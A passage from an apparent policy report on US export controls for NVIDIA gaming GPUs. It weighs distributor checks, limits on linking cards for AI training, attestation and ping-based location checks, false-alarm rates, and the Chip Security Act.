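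At first, the restrictions seemed to work well. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2013 that police had recorded roughly 24,000 methamphetamine lab incidents in 2004 and only about 7,000 in 2007. By 2010 the number had risen to around 15,000. The GAO attributed the rise to a simpler production method and to organised groups of stand-ins who each bought the legal amount. Electronic tracking blocked people who exceeded their limit, but it did not reduce the number of labs, because the stand-ins stayed within theirs.

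The economists Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg estimated in 2014 that state restrictions had cut the number of methamphetamine labs by about 36 percent, but they found no clear fall in use of the drug. Supplies from Mexico could replace what American labs no longer made.

Sellers can track gaming cards far more easily than boxes of pseudoephedrine tablets, because each card has a serial number and costs thousands of dollars. But a drug lab needs new supplies every week, which gives the police repeated chances to catch it, while a card works for years after a single purchase. Micro Center's declaration is also much weaker than the pseudoephedrine system, since other retailers have no duty to use it and cannot see its records. Checks like this will probably reduce small-scale resale, then push buyers toward stand-ins and foreign sellers.

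### Moving the checks to distributors

Grunewald and Fist recommend that chip companies and their distributors strengthen their own checks, demand the same from the firms they supply, and report to BIS on what they have done. They wrote about AI chips in general, but the proposal suits the RTX 5090 well. A distributor could ask for the end user, the destination and proof of earlier sales whenever a reseller orders more than, say, 50 cards a month. Few gamers would notice such a rule, and a laboratory buying eight cards would be well below the threshold.

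Resellers could split their orders among several distributors to stay under the threshold for bulk-purchase checks. Board partners know which distributor received each card, so they could catch some of this if distributors told them which serial numbers each reseller bought. Competing companies might be reluctant to share customer lists, so BIS or an independent auditor could hold the combined records instead.

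Grunewald and Fist also propose a duty to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip crosses a border or changes owner, but this would be harder to apply. Notices for whole shipments would be manageable, but notices for every change of owner would cover up to 100,000 new RTX 5090s a month as well as second-hand sales, and most would have to come from people who didn't know the rule existed. BIS could limit the duty to business sales above the same 50-card threshold.

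They also favour rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on a program for reporting financial fraud, and senators introduced a bill to create such rewards in April 2025. Rewards could be a cheap addition to distributor checks. If a warehouse employee packs 2,000 gaming cards for an unknown company with no shop, BIS is unlikely to find out unless the employee reports it, and the employee currently has little to gain by doing so.

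## Limiting how many gaming cards can work together

Checks on sales do little to stop a buyer who collects cards slowly or through many people. A limit on linking cards would make such a collection less useful. Each card would still run at full speed alone or with one other card, but a thousand of them could not efficiently train one model. Gamers would lose almost nothing if the limit did not affect ordinary traffic between the card and the PC. The limit would also not restrict what one card can do by itself, including running and fine-tuning mid-sized models.

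US export rules once considered link speed. Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a license for China only if it was both fast at arithmetic and able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. The RTX 4090 was fast enough, but its PCI Express connection carries only 64 gigabytes a second, so the rule did not cover it. NVIDIA also designed the H800, an H100 with slower links, to stay within the rule. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) puts the H800's NVLink bandwidth at about half the H100's and mentions a developer who trained on H800s because export controls ruled out H100s. Halving the link speed evidently did not prevent serious training. BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023, which brought the RTX 4090 under the controls.

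### What BIS asked for in October 2023

BIS asked the public for ideas for a better test in the same rule that dropped the old one. It wanted technical ways to keep controlled chips from "being used in conjunction with large numbers of other such items" to train large models with dangerous capabilities. Chips with such a limit could be exempt from the controls.

BIS was therefore offering a reward rather than proposing a requirement, and only for chips that were already controlled. Among today's gaming cards, those are the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090. If BIS had adopted the idea, NVIDIA might have been able to sell a full-speed RTX 5090 in China with a limit on linking cards together, instead of the RTX 5090D, which has slower AI arithmetic.

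BIS gave the example of a set of up to 256 AI chips that would exchange data freely with one another, while the set as a whole could exchange no more than 1 GB/s with anything outside it, in at least one direction. Each device would prove that it belonged to the set with a cryptographic signature, using a secret key held in a tamperproof part of its silicon. BIS asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent, along with estimates of their cost, development time and likely demand.

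The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) warned that foreign customers would avoid American chips with built-in governance features for fear that the US government could monitor them. The association also doubted that anyone could track the more than one trillion semiconductors shipped each year.

The warning about customers is plausible, but the trillion figure is irrelevant. BIS had asked about limiting how chips link together, which does not require tracking them, and only about the fastest AI chips. Even graphics boards of all kinds sell only about 45 million a year.

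The association suggested a different exemption, for any chip that shops sell from stock without restriction and that buyers can install themselves. The RTX 5090 fits that description almost perfectly, so it would be exempt from the controls without having to meet any technical limit.

BIS's later rules relied on speed, memory bandwidth and conditions on the buyer instead of limiting how many chips could be linked. Others have still proposed easing export limits in return for safeguards on the chips. For example, rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposed letting buyers in less trusted countries import extra chips, up to roughly 1,700, if BIS certified those chips as highly secure.

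### Limits that NVIDIA already imposes

NVIDIA already makes its gaming cards awkward to combine, and its main reason is probably commercial, since data-center GPUs cost far more.

| Limit on gaming cards | Since | Where the limit sits |
|---|---|---|
| No direct access to the card's memory over a network | 2012, when NVIDIA introduced the feature for professional and data-center GPUs | Driver |
| No use in data centers | December 2017 | Driver license |
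| No direct transfer between cards over PCI Express | 2018, with the RTX 20 series | Driver |
| No NVLink | October 2022, with the RTX 4090 | The card has no connector |

Direct network access lets a network adapter read a GPU's memory without first copying the data into the computer's main memory. Gaming cards need that extra copy to exchange data with another server. They also need it to exchange data with another card in the same PC, because the driver does not let one card write directly to another. Outside programmers have since undone the limit on card-to-card transfer.

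The license clause is a contract term and cannot physically stop anyone from breaking it. It made an exception for blockchain processing, and NVIDIA said at the time that it did not mean to stop researchers who used a few cards for noncommercial work. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) mention customers who bought large numbers of gaming GPUs and connected them for AI training in breach of NVIDIA's terms. They suggest that chip companies might welcome hardware that enforces such terms, because it would help keep their cheap products out of expensive markets.

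Removing NVLink is the hardest of these limits to reverse, but it mostly hurt workstation users. On the RTX 3090, NVLink joined only two cards, so it was nearly useless for building a large cluster. NVIDIA's motive may not have been purely commercial. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2022 that the company had wanted the space on the chip for more AI processing.

None of this stopped Puro-2B's developers from training it on 96 RTX 5090s, although they had to work around the slow links. Unlike NVIDIA's approach, a policy limit would need to let two cards work together in a workstation while preventing their use in clusters.

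### How a fixed set would work

The best-known design is the fixed set, which Kulp, Gonzales and five colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, proposed in January 2024. Their paper came out a day after the industry association's comments, and its subtitle begins with BIS's wording, "Developing Technical Solutions to Exempt Items". According to RAND's summary, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper analyses two mechanisms for limiting the use of American-designed chips, how attackers might defeat them, and how to protect them.

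Kulp also helped to write the 2025 study by O'Gara and colleagues, which describes how a fixed set would operate:

1. The manufacturer assembles a group of chips, called a pod, and authorises each chip to connect only to the others in it.
2. When two chips connect, each proves its identity with a key stored in a protected circuit.
3. Members of the pod exchange data at high speed, while a strict cap applies to all traffic with the outside.
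4. The chips test themselves for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they find any.

Encryption could enforce the third step. If a chip encrypts everything it sends at high speed, only a device with the right key can use the data. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the H100 already has circuits for encrypting its PCI Express traffic, though NVLink would need more of these circuits.

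O'Gara and colleagues also describe a looser version, the adjustable cap, in which each chip may connect to a certain number of others and a regulator can raise or lower that number. This would suit gaming cards better, because people buy them one at a time. If someone buys a second RTX 5090 a year after the first, the factory cannot have assembled the two as a pair. Replacing a broken card raises the same problem, and they list it as unsolved even for data centers.

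A harder problem is that a gaming card has only one link. On a data-center GPU, a designer can cap NVLink and the network while leaving the connection to the host computer fairly fast. O'Gara and colleagues warn that data could then travel between chips through the host, though more slowly, and suggest slowing that route as well. Gaming cards normally exchange data through the host. The same PCI Express slot carries a game's textures, a finished video and the corrections from a training run, which are hard to distinguish on the card.

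BIS's phrase about "at least one" direction would allow a cap on outgoing data alone, which is a partial answer. Games mostly send data into the card, and the picture usually leaves through a display cable rather than the slot. In training, every card has to send as well as receive, so the cap would hurt a training cluster much more than most players.

Some players would still notice a cap, because many laptops and some desktop PCs pass the finished picture back through the computer to another graphics chip. Sending uncompressed frames at 4K resolution and 120 frames a second takes about 4 GB/s, so a cap well below that would make the game unplayable on those machines.

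#### How close the technology is

A fixed set works only if it holds on nearly every device. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised chips might be enough to connect otherwise intact pods, so a modification that is too expensive to make on a thousand chips could still be worth making on a few.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, places enforcement built into hardware among the least mature. Ansari notes that the H100 already counts the data passing over its links, and RAND's researchers saw such counters as a possible starting point. But engineers designed the counters to find faults, and firmware can access them, so they would be weak protection against an owner who wants to cheat.

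Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work began in early 2027, cards with these limits would be ready between mid-2028 and 2031. The RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s already sold, roughly 3.4 million on the middle estimate, would not have the limits.

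Ansari argues that governments should aim for tamper-evident hardware, which shows signs of interference, because nobody can make hardware fully tamperproof. This works under a treaty with inspectors, but it is much less useful for cards in private homes or undeclared server rooms, which no inspector will check.

### Choosing the link speed

The case for a linking limit depends on the difference in traffic between training a model and running one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated it for data centers, using Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, and pods of 128 H100s:

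| Use of one pod | Traffic with the outside |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training with data parallelism | 131 GB/s |
| The same training with low-communication methods | 13.1 MB/s |
| Running the finished model | 85 KB/s |

For the middle row, they assumed developers could make the exchanges 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent. They suggested a cap of 125 KB/s per pod, which would slow even low-communication training about a hundredfold while leaving enough bandwidth for a chatbot's text input and output.

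They also found that with pipeline parallelism, a chain of pods under the cap could process only 1,250 tokens a second, even if the results passed between pods were compressed a hundredfold. Meta's training run processed about 2,000 times as many.

Scher and Thiergart, who sound much more hopeful than Ansari, rated this approach highly feasible within two years for data centers with special network equipment that cameras and inspectors would monitor. At 125 KB/s, loading the model would take about 75 days, so operators would need a physical switch that allowed full speed about once every 48 hours. None of this is possible with cards that people keep at home.

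Gaming cards therefore need a separate calculation. Suppose two RTX 5090s in a workstation share Llama 3.1 70B, stored at 4 bits per weight. One card holds the first half of the model's layers and passes 16 KB per token to the other. Writing an answer at the pair's top speed of 51 tokens a second requires less than 1 MB/s of bandwidth between them. Reading a 10,000-token prompt requires more, since it produces 164 MB of traffic and the arithmetic takes about 6.7 seconds at peak speed.

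Now suppose that 1,000 RTX 5090s train Qwen3-32B in 50 groups of 20. Each group holds one copy of the model, with a twentieth of it on each card. A training step covers 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens and takes 15.4 seconds of arithmetic at peak speed. During that step, a typical card has to send:

- 6.9 GB of results and corrections to its neighbours in the group
- at least 3.2 GB of weight corrections to the cards with the same part of the model in other groups

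The table shows the effect of capping everything one card sends to others. It assumes the training cards can compute and send at the same time, which favours the cluster. The last column uses Scher and Thiergart's assumptions for the weight corrections and compresses the rest of the traffic about a hundredfold, as Pluralis-8B's developers did. That leaves 69 megabytes per step.

| Cap per card | Two cards: time to read a 10,000-token prompt | 1,000 cards, ordinary training | 1,000 cards, low-communication training |
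|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s | 6.8 seconds | No slowdown | No slowdown |
| 100 MB/s | 8.3 seconds | 6.6 times slower | No slowdown |
| 10 MB/s | 23 seconds | 66 times slower | No slowdown |
| 1 MB/s | Nearly 3 minutes | 660 times slower | 4.5 times slower |
| 125 KB/s | 22 minutes | 5,200 times slower | 36 times slower |

A limit of about 100 MB/s is the best compromise against ordinary training. The workstation's owner would barely notice it when using a chatbot, but a three-month training run on the cluster would take about 20 months. BIS's figure of 1 GB/s would achieve nothing if it applied to each card, but in BIS's example 256 chips shared it, which leaves about 4 MB/s each.

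Even a 100 MB/s limit would hurt some small users. If two RTX 5090s trained a model with 1.5 billion weights in steps of 500,000 tokens, each would need 30 seconds per step to send its corrections. One card could do all the arithmetic for that step in about 21 seconds, so the second card wouldn't speed up training unless its owner also switched to low-communication methods.

Low-communication training methods are the main difficulty. A cap has to fall to around 1 MB/s before it seriously slows the low-communication run, and at that speed the two-card workstation takes nearly three minutes to read a prompt. No single cap on all traffic between cards can stop the cluster and still leave the workstation usable.

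A fixed set of two cards comes closer. The two cards could exchange encrypted data at full speed, even through the PC's main memory, but would share a 1 MB/s limit on all other data they sent. The workstation would process prompts as fast as before, and the low-communication run would still be 4.5 times slower.

The limit would also interfere with other uses of the card. Recording a game at 4K takes about 6 MB/s, and saving a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-32B at 16 bits would take almost 18 hours under the limit. A card could allow short bursts at full speed, but low-communication training also sends data in bursts, so a generous allowance would help the cluster too.

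### What a linking limit would miss

The limit would not affect most of the AI work that people do on gaming cards. A company with 1,000 cards can run a separate copy of a 32-billion-weight model on each one, with only text passing in and out. Scher and Thiergart note that training could also shift toward work that needs little communication between cards. If developers use most of their computing power to have models generate practice material, a limit on links would slow only the part of training that changes the weights.

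Low-communication methods are also still improving. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that fixed sets will bring modest benefits in the near term, then quickly lose their effect. It recommends using them only alongside measures that track or limit total computing power.

However, the low-communication column in the table probably overstates the cluster's performance. It assumes that several kinds of compression work together at full strength, though developers have mostly tested them separately or on smaller models. It also counts only the time lost to waiting, not the computation wasted as copies of the model drift apart. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that training over slow links of about 12.5 MB/s costs roughly three times as much as training in one place.

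Rahman does not consider a threefold cost much of a barrier for a well-funded developer. It matters more for gaming cards, which at October 2026 prices already cost about 2.5 times as much as a B300 server for the same training arithmetic. If the two multiples compounded, the cards would cost more than seven times as much as the server. Leading models would also move well ahead during an extra year of training.

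Training a leading model on gaming cards is already impractical, so today a linking limit would mostly block something that hardly anyone attempts. The stronger argument for the limit comes from BIS's original offer. A company that accepted it could sell faster cards to more countries, and the US government could worry less about where they went.

### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The nearest precedent for building a limit into gaming cards is Lite Hash Rate, which NVIDIA introduced with the RTX 3060 in February 2021. Cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers could not find them. NVIDIA designed the RTX 3060 to detect the calculations used to mine Ethereum, then the most profitable coin for graphics cards, and cut the mining speed by about half. From May 2021, it also put the limit on new RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards.

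NVIDIA said the driver, the card's firmware and the chip checked one another, so nobody could remove the limit by changing only one of them. But NVIDIA's mistake with a driver partly undid the limit within weeks, and it was completely undone by May 2022.

The limit had lasted, at least in part, for about 15 months. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, so the limit hindered miners for most of the period that mattered. It held up better than its reputation suggests, though cards remained scarce and expensive throughout 2021. An AI policy would need a limit to last much longer, because cards stay useful for many years and nobody expects AI training to end on a known date.

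A linking limit would be simpler than Lite Hash Rate in one respect, because it would only have to count the bytes sent between cards. Lite Hash Rate relied on guessing what a program was doing, which gave miners a chance to disguise their programs and risked slowing software unrelated to mining.

NVIDIA also sold cards without display outputs for miners. One of them, the CMP 170HX, used the same chip design as the A100 data-center GPU but had only 8 GB of memory and a PCI Express link of about 1 GB/s. NVIDIA also deliberately slowed its arithmetic in a common number format. The card still had very fast memory, at about 1,500 GB/s, because Ethereum mining depended on memory speed.

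When mining ended, people looked for other uses for these cards. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) tested the CMP 170HX on language models. Software changes raised its speed in the restricted number format more than 15-fold, and some language models ran over three times as fast. The changes could not add memory or speed up the link.

Limiting a chip's links does not make it useless for AI, even when the maker has also restricted its arithmetic. The card's link was as slow as the one in BIS's example, and it could not exchange data with any other chip at full speed, but it could still run a small chatbot. An 8-billion-weight model stored at 4 bits per weight takes up half the card's memory, and the card's memory bandwidth is almost 1.5 times that of an RTX 4090.

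These cases suggest that a limit lasts longest when the maker leaves a part out of the card. People have undone limits that relied on drivers, but nobody has given the RTX 4090 a working NVLink connection. A software limit can fail on every card at once, as the RTX 5090D's cap might. If a part is missing, owners have to modify each card individually, and some modifications are impossible.

A limit built into silicon also can't be corrected if the designer chooses badly. A cap of 100 MB/s, for example, would already be too loose to constrain the best low-communication methods. A regulator could change a limit set in firmware, but the card would then have to accept outside instructions, verify that they were genuine, and block a return to older versions. Owners who might accept a fixed limit on linking could reasonably object to a card whose abilities someone else can reduce after they have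 bought it.

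## Building identity and location checks into gaming cards

An identity check could show which card someone is using, even after a workshop has moved its processor to a new board, and a location check could show roughly where the card is. A limit on linking cards wouldn't show who has them or where they are. NVIDIA already offers much of the technology for these checks on data-center GPUs. It would be harder to use on gaming cards, mainly because honest owners often do things that a server would flag as suspicious, such as staying offline for months.

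### What a check needs

A complete check has five parts:

1. **A secret key in each chip.** The factory gives every chip a different secret number that software cannot read. The manufacturer certifies a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to test a signature, but only that chip can produce one.
2. **Verified start-up software.** When the card starts, it runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and it records which version it loaded.
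3. **A signed reply to a challenge.** A server sends the card a random number, and the card signs it together with the firmware record. The number is new each time, so nobody can reuse an old reply. This exchange is called attestation.
4. **A server that judges the reply.** It tests the signature, compares the firmware with an approved list and looks for the card on a list of stolen or compromised ones.
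5. **A rule for what follows a failure.** The server might log the failure, warn the owner or notify BIS. It might also withhold a permission that the card needs to keep working.

*Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the technical volume of a study of hardware guarantees, describes two firmware protections. Secure Boot rejects firmware without the manufacturer's signature, and rollback protection rejects firmware whose version number is below a minimum stored in secure memory. Without rollback protection, an owner could reinstall signed firmware from before the identity and location checks were added.

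A gaming card has no network port, so it has to send messages through the PC, where the owner can block them. The server cannot distinguish a blocked card from one in a PC that is switched off. Smugglers can therefore simply keep their cards offline unless there is a penalty for cards that don't respond, but that penalty would also affect people without a working internet connection. A renewable license is this stricter kind of check, and Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update might be enough to add one to existing AI chips.

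### Finding a card by signal delay

*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the usual way to check a chip's location. A server in a known place pings the chip and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

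Timing a card's replies to a server can prove that the card is nearby, but not that it is far away. An owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, and sending the traffic through another country only makes the card look more distant. The replies need a signature because otherwise any computer near the server could answer in the card's place. Each millisecond spent signing adds 100 kilometres to the measured distance. Designers can avoid this by timing a very simple exchange and having the card sign a record of it afterwards.

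The server can rule out that a card is in China only if it is close enough to the card. The table assumes a server in the same city as the card and uses approximate straight-line distances.

| Card's location | Distance to the nearest part of mainland China or Hainan | Slowest reply that rules China out |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 8,300 km | 83 ms |
| Singapore | 2,000 km | 20 ms |
| Tokyo | 1,100 km | 11 ms |
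| Seoul | 380 km | 3.8 ms |
| Taipei | 170 km | 1.7 ms |
| Hanoi | 140 km | 1.4 ms |

A data center can often reach a server in the same city in under a millisecond, so the method could work for data centers in all six places. A home fibre connection usually takes several milliseconds, and cable or telephone lines often take 10 to 30. With these delays, nearly every card in Los Angeles would pass, as would most in Singapore, but a gamer in Taipei or Hanoi would probably fail every time without having moved the card. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply removes delays caused by busy networks, but not those built into the connection.

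These limits are also slightly generous, because microwave links carry signals through air at almost the speed of light, about 1.5 times as fast as fibre. A strict proof of location would therefore need replies in a third less time.

### What GeForce cards have today

GeForce cards already have part of what identity and location checks need. Since the GTX 900 series of 2014, NVIDIA's gaming chips have required signed firmware for important functions. Each card also has an identifier that software can read, but the card doesn't sign this identifier for an outside server, so a program on the PC can report a false one.

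NVIDIA offers full attestation on the H100 and later data-center GPUs as part of confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted so that a server's operator cannot read what a customer is processing. Attestation gives the customer the proof they need that the GPU is genuine before they send it anything secret. Gamers don't need this proof, and NVIDIA does not offer attestation on GeForce cards. However, NVIDIA does offer it on the Server Edition of the RTX PRO 6000, which has the same chip as the RTX 5090.

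NVIDIA's location software is also for data centers. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the company announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Customers can use it to monitor their chips across several sites, and it could indicate which country each chip is in. NVIDIA would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. It is optional, and a smuggler has no reason to install it, so its main use is to let honest customers show where their chips are.

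### New silicon or new firmware

| Part of the check | RTX 5090 today | What NVIDIA would probably have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key | None offered for attestation | A factory step, if the shared chip already has the circuits; otherwise new silicon |
| Verified start-up | Signed firmware | A signed record of the version loaded, and strict rollback protection |
| Signed reply | Not offered | New firmware, if the chip has a key |
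| Server | NVIDIA runs one for data-center GPUs | Capacity for millions of homes, and a much longer list of approved firmware |
| Consequence of failure | None | Nothing on the card if the server only reports; new firmware if the card slows down or stops |

The RTX 5090 may therefore need less new hardware than expected. Its chip presumably contains the attestation circuits that the Server Edition uses, though NVIDIA has not said whether it also puts keys into the chips for its gaming cards. If it doesn't, a firmware update cannot give cards already sold a key as secure as one installed at the factory.

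New circuits would take up little space on the chip. Ansari describes a proposal for small blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each that check a license before the chip can work. Ten thousand such blocks would occupy less than 1 percent of an H100. Time is a larger obstacle than space, as it would be for a limit on linking chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding hardware to all the leading AI chip designs would take one to four years.

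Gamers also replace their hardware slowly. If cards last ten years, a design change started in early 2027 would take until 2038 to 2041 to reach nearly every card in use. A firmware update could reach cards sooner, but owners have to install it, and few would choose an update whose only effect is to report on them. NVIDIA could require the update for new games, but people who use their cards only for AI could keep the old driver.

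The protection would also have to withstand tampering by an owner with tools and time. CNAS warns that commercial security features are not usually designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Petrie and Aarne add that Secure Boot does not fully protect firmware against physical attacks.

### What changes in a home

A company that runs 10,000 data-center GPUs knows where they are, keeps them online and employs people to deal with a failed check. Home users differ in ways that affect almost every part of the checks' design.

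Gaming cards may be offline for long periods, such as when a student leaves a PC at home for a term or a shop keeps a card in its box for a year. A rule that allows six months between checks would accommodate most of these people, but it would also let a smuggler use a card freely for six months after each successful check.

Resale need not interfere with location checks, because a check has to identify the card but not its owner. It becomes a problem if the server keeps a list of owners or penalises a card for something a previous owner did. Someone who buys a used RTX 5090, for example, has no way of knowing whether it missed its checks for five months.

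**Repairs and modifications.** The key is in the processor, so it would still identify the processor to investigators after a workshop had moved it to a new circuit board and discarded the old serial-number label. If the signed reply also included the amount of memory, it could reveal an RTX 4090 modified to have 48 gigabytes. But an honest repairer may also move a processor to a donor board, and enthusiasts install other board partners' signed firmware to raise their cards' power limits. A server that treats any unexpected combination of hardware and firmware as tampering would flag these cards too.

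**Board designs.** NVIDIA's data-center GPUs come in a few standard forms, but gaming cards come in many more. If eleven board partners each make ten versions of six gaming cards, one generation has 660 designs, and several generations are in use at once. Each design also has its own firmware and updates. A list of approved designs and firmware versions would run to thousands of entries, and one missing entry could cause every card of that model to fail the check.

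Gaming cards have long lifetimes. NVIDIA stopped regular driver updates for the GTX 900 series in late 2025, 11 years after launch. Someone would have to run the server that checks the cards for at least that long, and replace any cryptography that became unsafe in the meantime. If the cards needed authorization from the server to work, they would all stop working if the company shut it down.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that AI developers might tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances and 5 percent if regulation required it. On an RTX 5090 at its launch price, that is $20 to $40 in ordinary circumstances and $100 under regulation. This would probably pay for the hardware, but it would also have to cover a decade of support for owners unfamiliar with attestation.

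### How many owners would lose a working card

The table shows how many of 10 million honest owners would lose the use of their cards, assuming that a failed check disables the card and that errors occur at random.

| Annual error rate | Owners affected each year | Owners affected at least once in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 956,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | About 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | About 10,000 |

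With a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent a year, 27 people a day would lose the use of a working card. At the same rate, a data center with 10,000 GPUs would have ten false alarms a year, and the operator could use spares while the manufacturer resolved them.

An annual error rate of 0.1 percent is also harder to achieve than it sounds, because a card that checks in every week could fail only about once in 52,000 checks. An error rate of 0.1 percent per check would affect about 507,000 owners in a year. Real errors would also be concentrated among people with slow connections or unusual firmware, whose checks would fail repeatedly.

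The share of alarms that are correct depends on how many cards have been diverted. If 10,000 of the 10 million cards have been diverted and the check finds 90 percent of them in its first year, it produces 9,000 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If 170,000 have been diverted, the middle estimate of what one buyer could gather, it produces 153,000 correct alarms, and only 6 percent of all alarms are false. But most of the correct alarms would come in the first year, while the false ones would continue every year.

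These numbers are a strong reason not to shut cards down automatically. If a failure only creates a report, an error means no more than an email or a phone call for the owner. BIS would still have thousands of false reports to sort through, so it would need to look for patterns, such as 200 cards from one distributor that stop responding in the same month.

### Whether the Chip Security Act covers gaming cards

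The Chip Security Act is a US bill that would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether they have been diverted. Its treatment of the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, the gaming cards above the 4,800 TPP threshold, has changed between versions.

| Version | Treatment of the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 |
|---|---|
| Bill as introduced, May 2025 | Covered, because the bill applied to products in entry 3A090 and its counterpart for computers |
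| Redraft, July 2025 | Still within the definition, but the Commerce Department could exempt products not marketed for AI data centers |
| Amendment for the annual defense bill, June 2026 | Excluded, as long as they are not "designed or marketed for use in a data center" |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) used export classification to define which products it covered. The House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) added the power to exempt products and extended the deadline for the first requirements from 180 days to a year.

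Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who is the bill's main sponsor in the House, made the possible exemption definite in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). The exemption also applies to products that contain a covered chip, so the RTX 5090 would be exempt even though the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, which uses the same chip, would not. A board partner that advertised an RTX 5090 for servers could lose the exemption for that model. The wording closely follows Note 2 to entry 3A090 but has no TPP ceiling, so a much faster gaming card would also be exempt.

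The amendment also does not apply inside the United States. For hardware abroad, the Commerce Department could accept periodic inspections or an American company's sworn inventory instead of a ping, and the amendment does not direct the department to require physical changes to hardware for location checks. Even a covered data-center GPU might therefore need no new feature.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying out the committee's version would cost the federal government $12 million through 2031, assuming Congress provides the money.

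The bill was not yet law in mid-November 2026. Newsroom America listed it as one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defense bill. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) expected the final text in December and objected that the deadlines were too long, because improved mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the bill passes. The exemption depends on how the final text defines "covered integrated circuit product", so exporters of gaming cards should check that definition.

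NVIDIA announced an expansion of its export control and national security programs on November 30, in the week its chief executive was due to testify before Congress (Dille 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

### Back doors and kill switches

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain the alleged risk of back doors (hidden ways into a device) in its H20 data-center chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips but published no technical evidence of a back door. The bill was therefore causing NVIDIA trouble in China before it had reached a committee vote.

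NVIDIA replied a few days later in a post by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Reber denied that the company's GPUs had any of these and argued that they never should, because criminals and hostile states would try to exploit them. He distinguished them from features such as finding or wiping a lost phone, which the owner controls. His main example was the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that let the government decrypt private communications. Researchers soon found flaws in it, and the project failed.

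Supporters of location checks also cite the Clipper chip, as an example of bad design. CNAS contrasts it with the security module in Apple's iPhones and argues that a good mechanism does not need secret monitoring or a back door. The Clipper scheme required the government to keep copies of secret keys, whereas a server that checks a card's location needs only the public key and cannot use it to read the owner's files or stop the card.

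Supporters can also cite a clause in Huizenga's amendment that says the measure does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. But the clause does not forbid the department from requiring them, and it leaves the department's other export powers intact, so a cautious foreign buyer might not find it very reassuring.

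FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group, presents the bill as a way to "detect and prevent" smuggling. Without a kill switch, a location check can only detect smuggling, because a smuggled card would keep working in China. Any prevention would come from the risk that BIS traces the shipment and cuts off the seller. That deterrent is weaker for gaming cards, because a distributor can plausibly say it sold the cards to thousands of unknown customers.

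The industry has also questioned whether the technology would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could meet them. He had no written confirmation, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. His account is plausible given what NVIDIA already sells for data centers, but it is not evidence that the checks would work in homes.

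Reber's warning applies most strongly to checks that can stop a card from working. Attackers who took over the server running such a check, or stole the key that authorises cards to run, could disable millions of PCs at once. Taking over a server that only receives reports would let them do much less damage, though they might learn where owners live from their internet addresses. As supporters say, a card can prove its location without a remote shutdown feature. But NVIDIA can change its signed firmware later, so owners would have to trust that neither the company nor a government would use an update to add one.

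An identity check without a location check avoids most of this dispute. If each gaming card had a secret key but never contacted a server on its own, an investigator who seized one could plug it in, request a signed reply and learn which board partner had received the chip. The card would work offline, and a false alarm could not disable it. BIS could trace only cards it had already found, but it could do so even if a workshop had rebuilt them.

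## How PC owners have responded to identity checks in hardware

Companies have built identity checks into home computers and consoles several times since 1999. Intel gave up its processor serial number and Microsoft dropped the Xbox One's daily online check after owners protested. But Windows 11, which requires a security chip, has more than a billion users, and several popular online games now block PCs that fail a check. The checks that lasted mostly came with something owners wanted and could not easily get elsewhere. A check meant to catch smugglers has no benefit for gamers, so whether they accepted it would depend on how noticeable it was and how much they wanted the card.

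### Intel's Pentium III serial number

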